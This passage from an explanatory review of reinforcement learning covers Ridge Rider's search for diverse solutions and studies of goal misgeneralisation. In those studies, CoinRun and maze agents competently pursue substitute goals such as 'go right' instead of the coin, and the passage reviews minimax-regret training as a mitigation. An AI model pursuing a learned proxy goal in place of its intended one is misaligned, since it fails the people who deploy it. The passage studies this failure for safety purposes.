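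In the last two rows, a language model writes a policy as a computer program. It is told to make the program work with independently written partners, but it tests and revises the program using only self-play scores. For the last row, GPT-6 Astra read the human conventions before writing its program, and a neural network was then trained by self-play with an added term for imitating that program. In Yokai with nine cards, Astra's programs averaged 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 6.6 and 4.8 for Other-Play. Knowledge from pretraining may help independent runs arrive at the same conventions. The instructions also matter. In a cooking game, more capable models told only to maximise their self-play score did better in self-play but had a wider gap between self-play and cross-play.

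### Ridge Rider

All these methods are designed to make every run reach a compatible solution. Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Ridge Rider*, instead search for many different solutions and choose among them afterwards. Repeating gradient descent with new seeds is a poor way to find different solutions, because the runs tend to reach the same kind.

The reason is easiest to see near a saddle point. Suppose the loss there is −2x² − ½y², so it curves downward four times as strongly along x as along y. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1.4 and y by 1.1. After ten steps, a run that starts at (0.01, 0.01) reaches about (0.29, 0.03). It has moved almost entirely along x, so any solutions that lie along y will be hard to find.

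Ridge Rider follows the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives, which are the directions x and y in this example. The eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. The algorithm is:

1. Start at a saddle point that all the symmetries leave unchanged. For a simple policy this means giving every action about the same probability.
2. Find the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, and make a copy of the weights for each one.
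3. Move each copy a small step along its eigenvector, recompute the eigenvectors, and continue along the one closest to the previous direction.
4. Stop when the direction changes too abruptly, the curvature is no longer negative or the loss stops improving. Then branch again from that point.
5. When no downward curvature remains, finish with ordinary gradient descent.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on decision trees in which each path ends in a reward of 10 or −1. Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the endings with a reward of 10, while gradient descent with the same number of steps found at most 50%.

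They also used a harder lever game, in which seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. Interchangeable levers have equal eigenvalues, so their order in the list of directions varies from run to run. The 0.6 lever has a distinct eigenvalue, so its place in the list stays the same. The players agree beforehand to repeat the search several times and use whichever place in the list gives the best cross-play score. Places that lead to the levers paying 1 score about 1/7, those that lead to the levers paying 0.8 score 0.4, and the place of the 0.6 lever scores 0.6. Ridge Rider therefore found the 0.6 lever without being given the symmetries.

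A version of Ridge Rider can also search for rules that hold across several datasets. In Coloured MNIST, the shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training got 87.4% right in training and 17.8% in the test. Ridge Rider, searching for directions with the same curvature in both training sets, got 65.5% in training and 58.4% in the test. A rival method designed for such problems got 65.7% in the test. The colour rule has a lower training loss than the shape rule, so the failure of ordinary training resembles the surgical-ink case more than the cow-on-grass case.

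The method is hard to scale. The largest network in the ordinary digit experiments had about 100,000 weights, so its matrix of second derivatives has about 10 billion entries. Parker-Holder and colleagues used an approximation that never computes the full matrix, and reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST. Harder problems would need a way to handle noisy estimates and a way to find eigenvectors whose curvature isn't among the most extreme with less computation. The researchers do not claim that the method will ever compete with SGD as a general optimiser.

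### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn a rule that earns full reward in training but leads it to competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from failures in which the agent stops acting competently.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. In another test, they made the wall at the end passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. A similar agent, trained in mazes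 with cheese always in the top right corner, went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

This behaviour was consistent across seeds, unlike the conventions in Hanabi, so training ten agents and looking for disagreements would not expose it. All ten would run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such substitute goals when they are simpler than the intended one, or give feedback more often. An agent can go right without recognising the coin. The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

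Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that percentage reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that only goes right tends to miss the coin, so it earns less reward than an agent that goes to the coin.

### Training on the worst cases

Training may not correct an unintended behaviour that lowers reward in only a small share of levels. Suppose the best return in every maze is 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. An agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in expected return, so training may stop before correcting it. If users later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent could fail every time.

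In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose training the agent to minimize its highest regret on any maze, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. Against the corner-seeking agent, it would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret can be 1 instead of an average of 0.001. They prove that if a policy can see the whole maze and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return on any mixture of the same mazes is within ε of the best possible.

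In practice, the adversary stores mazes with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The most advanced version also edits these mazes to make new ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based methods with ordinary training on random mazes in three tasks. To learn the right goal, ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to be revealing in two tasks and about 1% in the third. When the substitute goal was the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. When given the true best return for each maze, the editing method was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes they tried, down to 0.001%.

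That information is rarely available. The usual estimate of regret takes the highest return any attempt achieved on the maze and subtracts the agent's current average. In a task where the agent collects keys to open chests, it rarely got a high return by luck, so the estimates were too low, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. All the methods also need a simulator that can produce mazes that separate the two goals, and a reward that is correct in those mazes. Without such mazes, the adversary can't break a tie between the goals.

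### Colour, shape and the seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out where this preference comes from. They first noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20%. They redrew the objects, made the mazes smaller and trained 100 agents per setting with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the training mazes. The table describes agents trained to reach a yellow line.

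| Background | Choice in the test | Preferences of the 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line and others the gem |
| Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |

The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses green will go to a green line, while one that uses red may ignore the green line and go to the yellow gem. Both rules work equally well in training, and the seed largely determines which one the agent learns. Most agents remained competent in the first two tests, so confusion alone doesn't explain their different choices.

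This explanation is incomplete. With black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Agents trained on a red line should have had only one channel to use, but they still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not identify why. The researchers expected all the agents to have converged by the end of training, but did not select agents with exactly the same reward.

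Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both stayed highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a behaviour appears in one run in 512, a developer who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it.

### From mazes to language models

An agent's earlier training can also influence its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. They then had the agents choose between pairs of objects. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could significantly change the final preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the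 opposite of the yellow gem result. The study varied the sequence of tasks and not the seed, so it shows that training history matters, but not how much two runs with the same history would differ.

There is much less evidence about equal-reward runs of language models. The closest comparisons are the groups of three runs whose response lengths, or dependence on written reasoning, varied with the seed. Neither comparison tested whether the models had learned different goals. It isn't clear whether anyone has published the equivalent of the maze experiment for a language model. That experiment would repeat the reinforcement learning stage many times, keep the runs with matching reward, and test them in situations where the goals they might have learned call for different actions. Training hundreds of maze agents was practical because one simplified agent took about 40 minutes to train on a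 single graphics processor.
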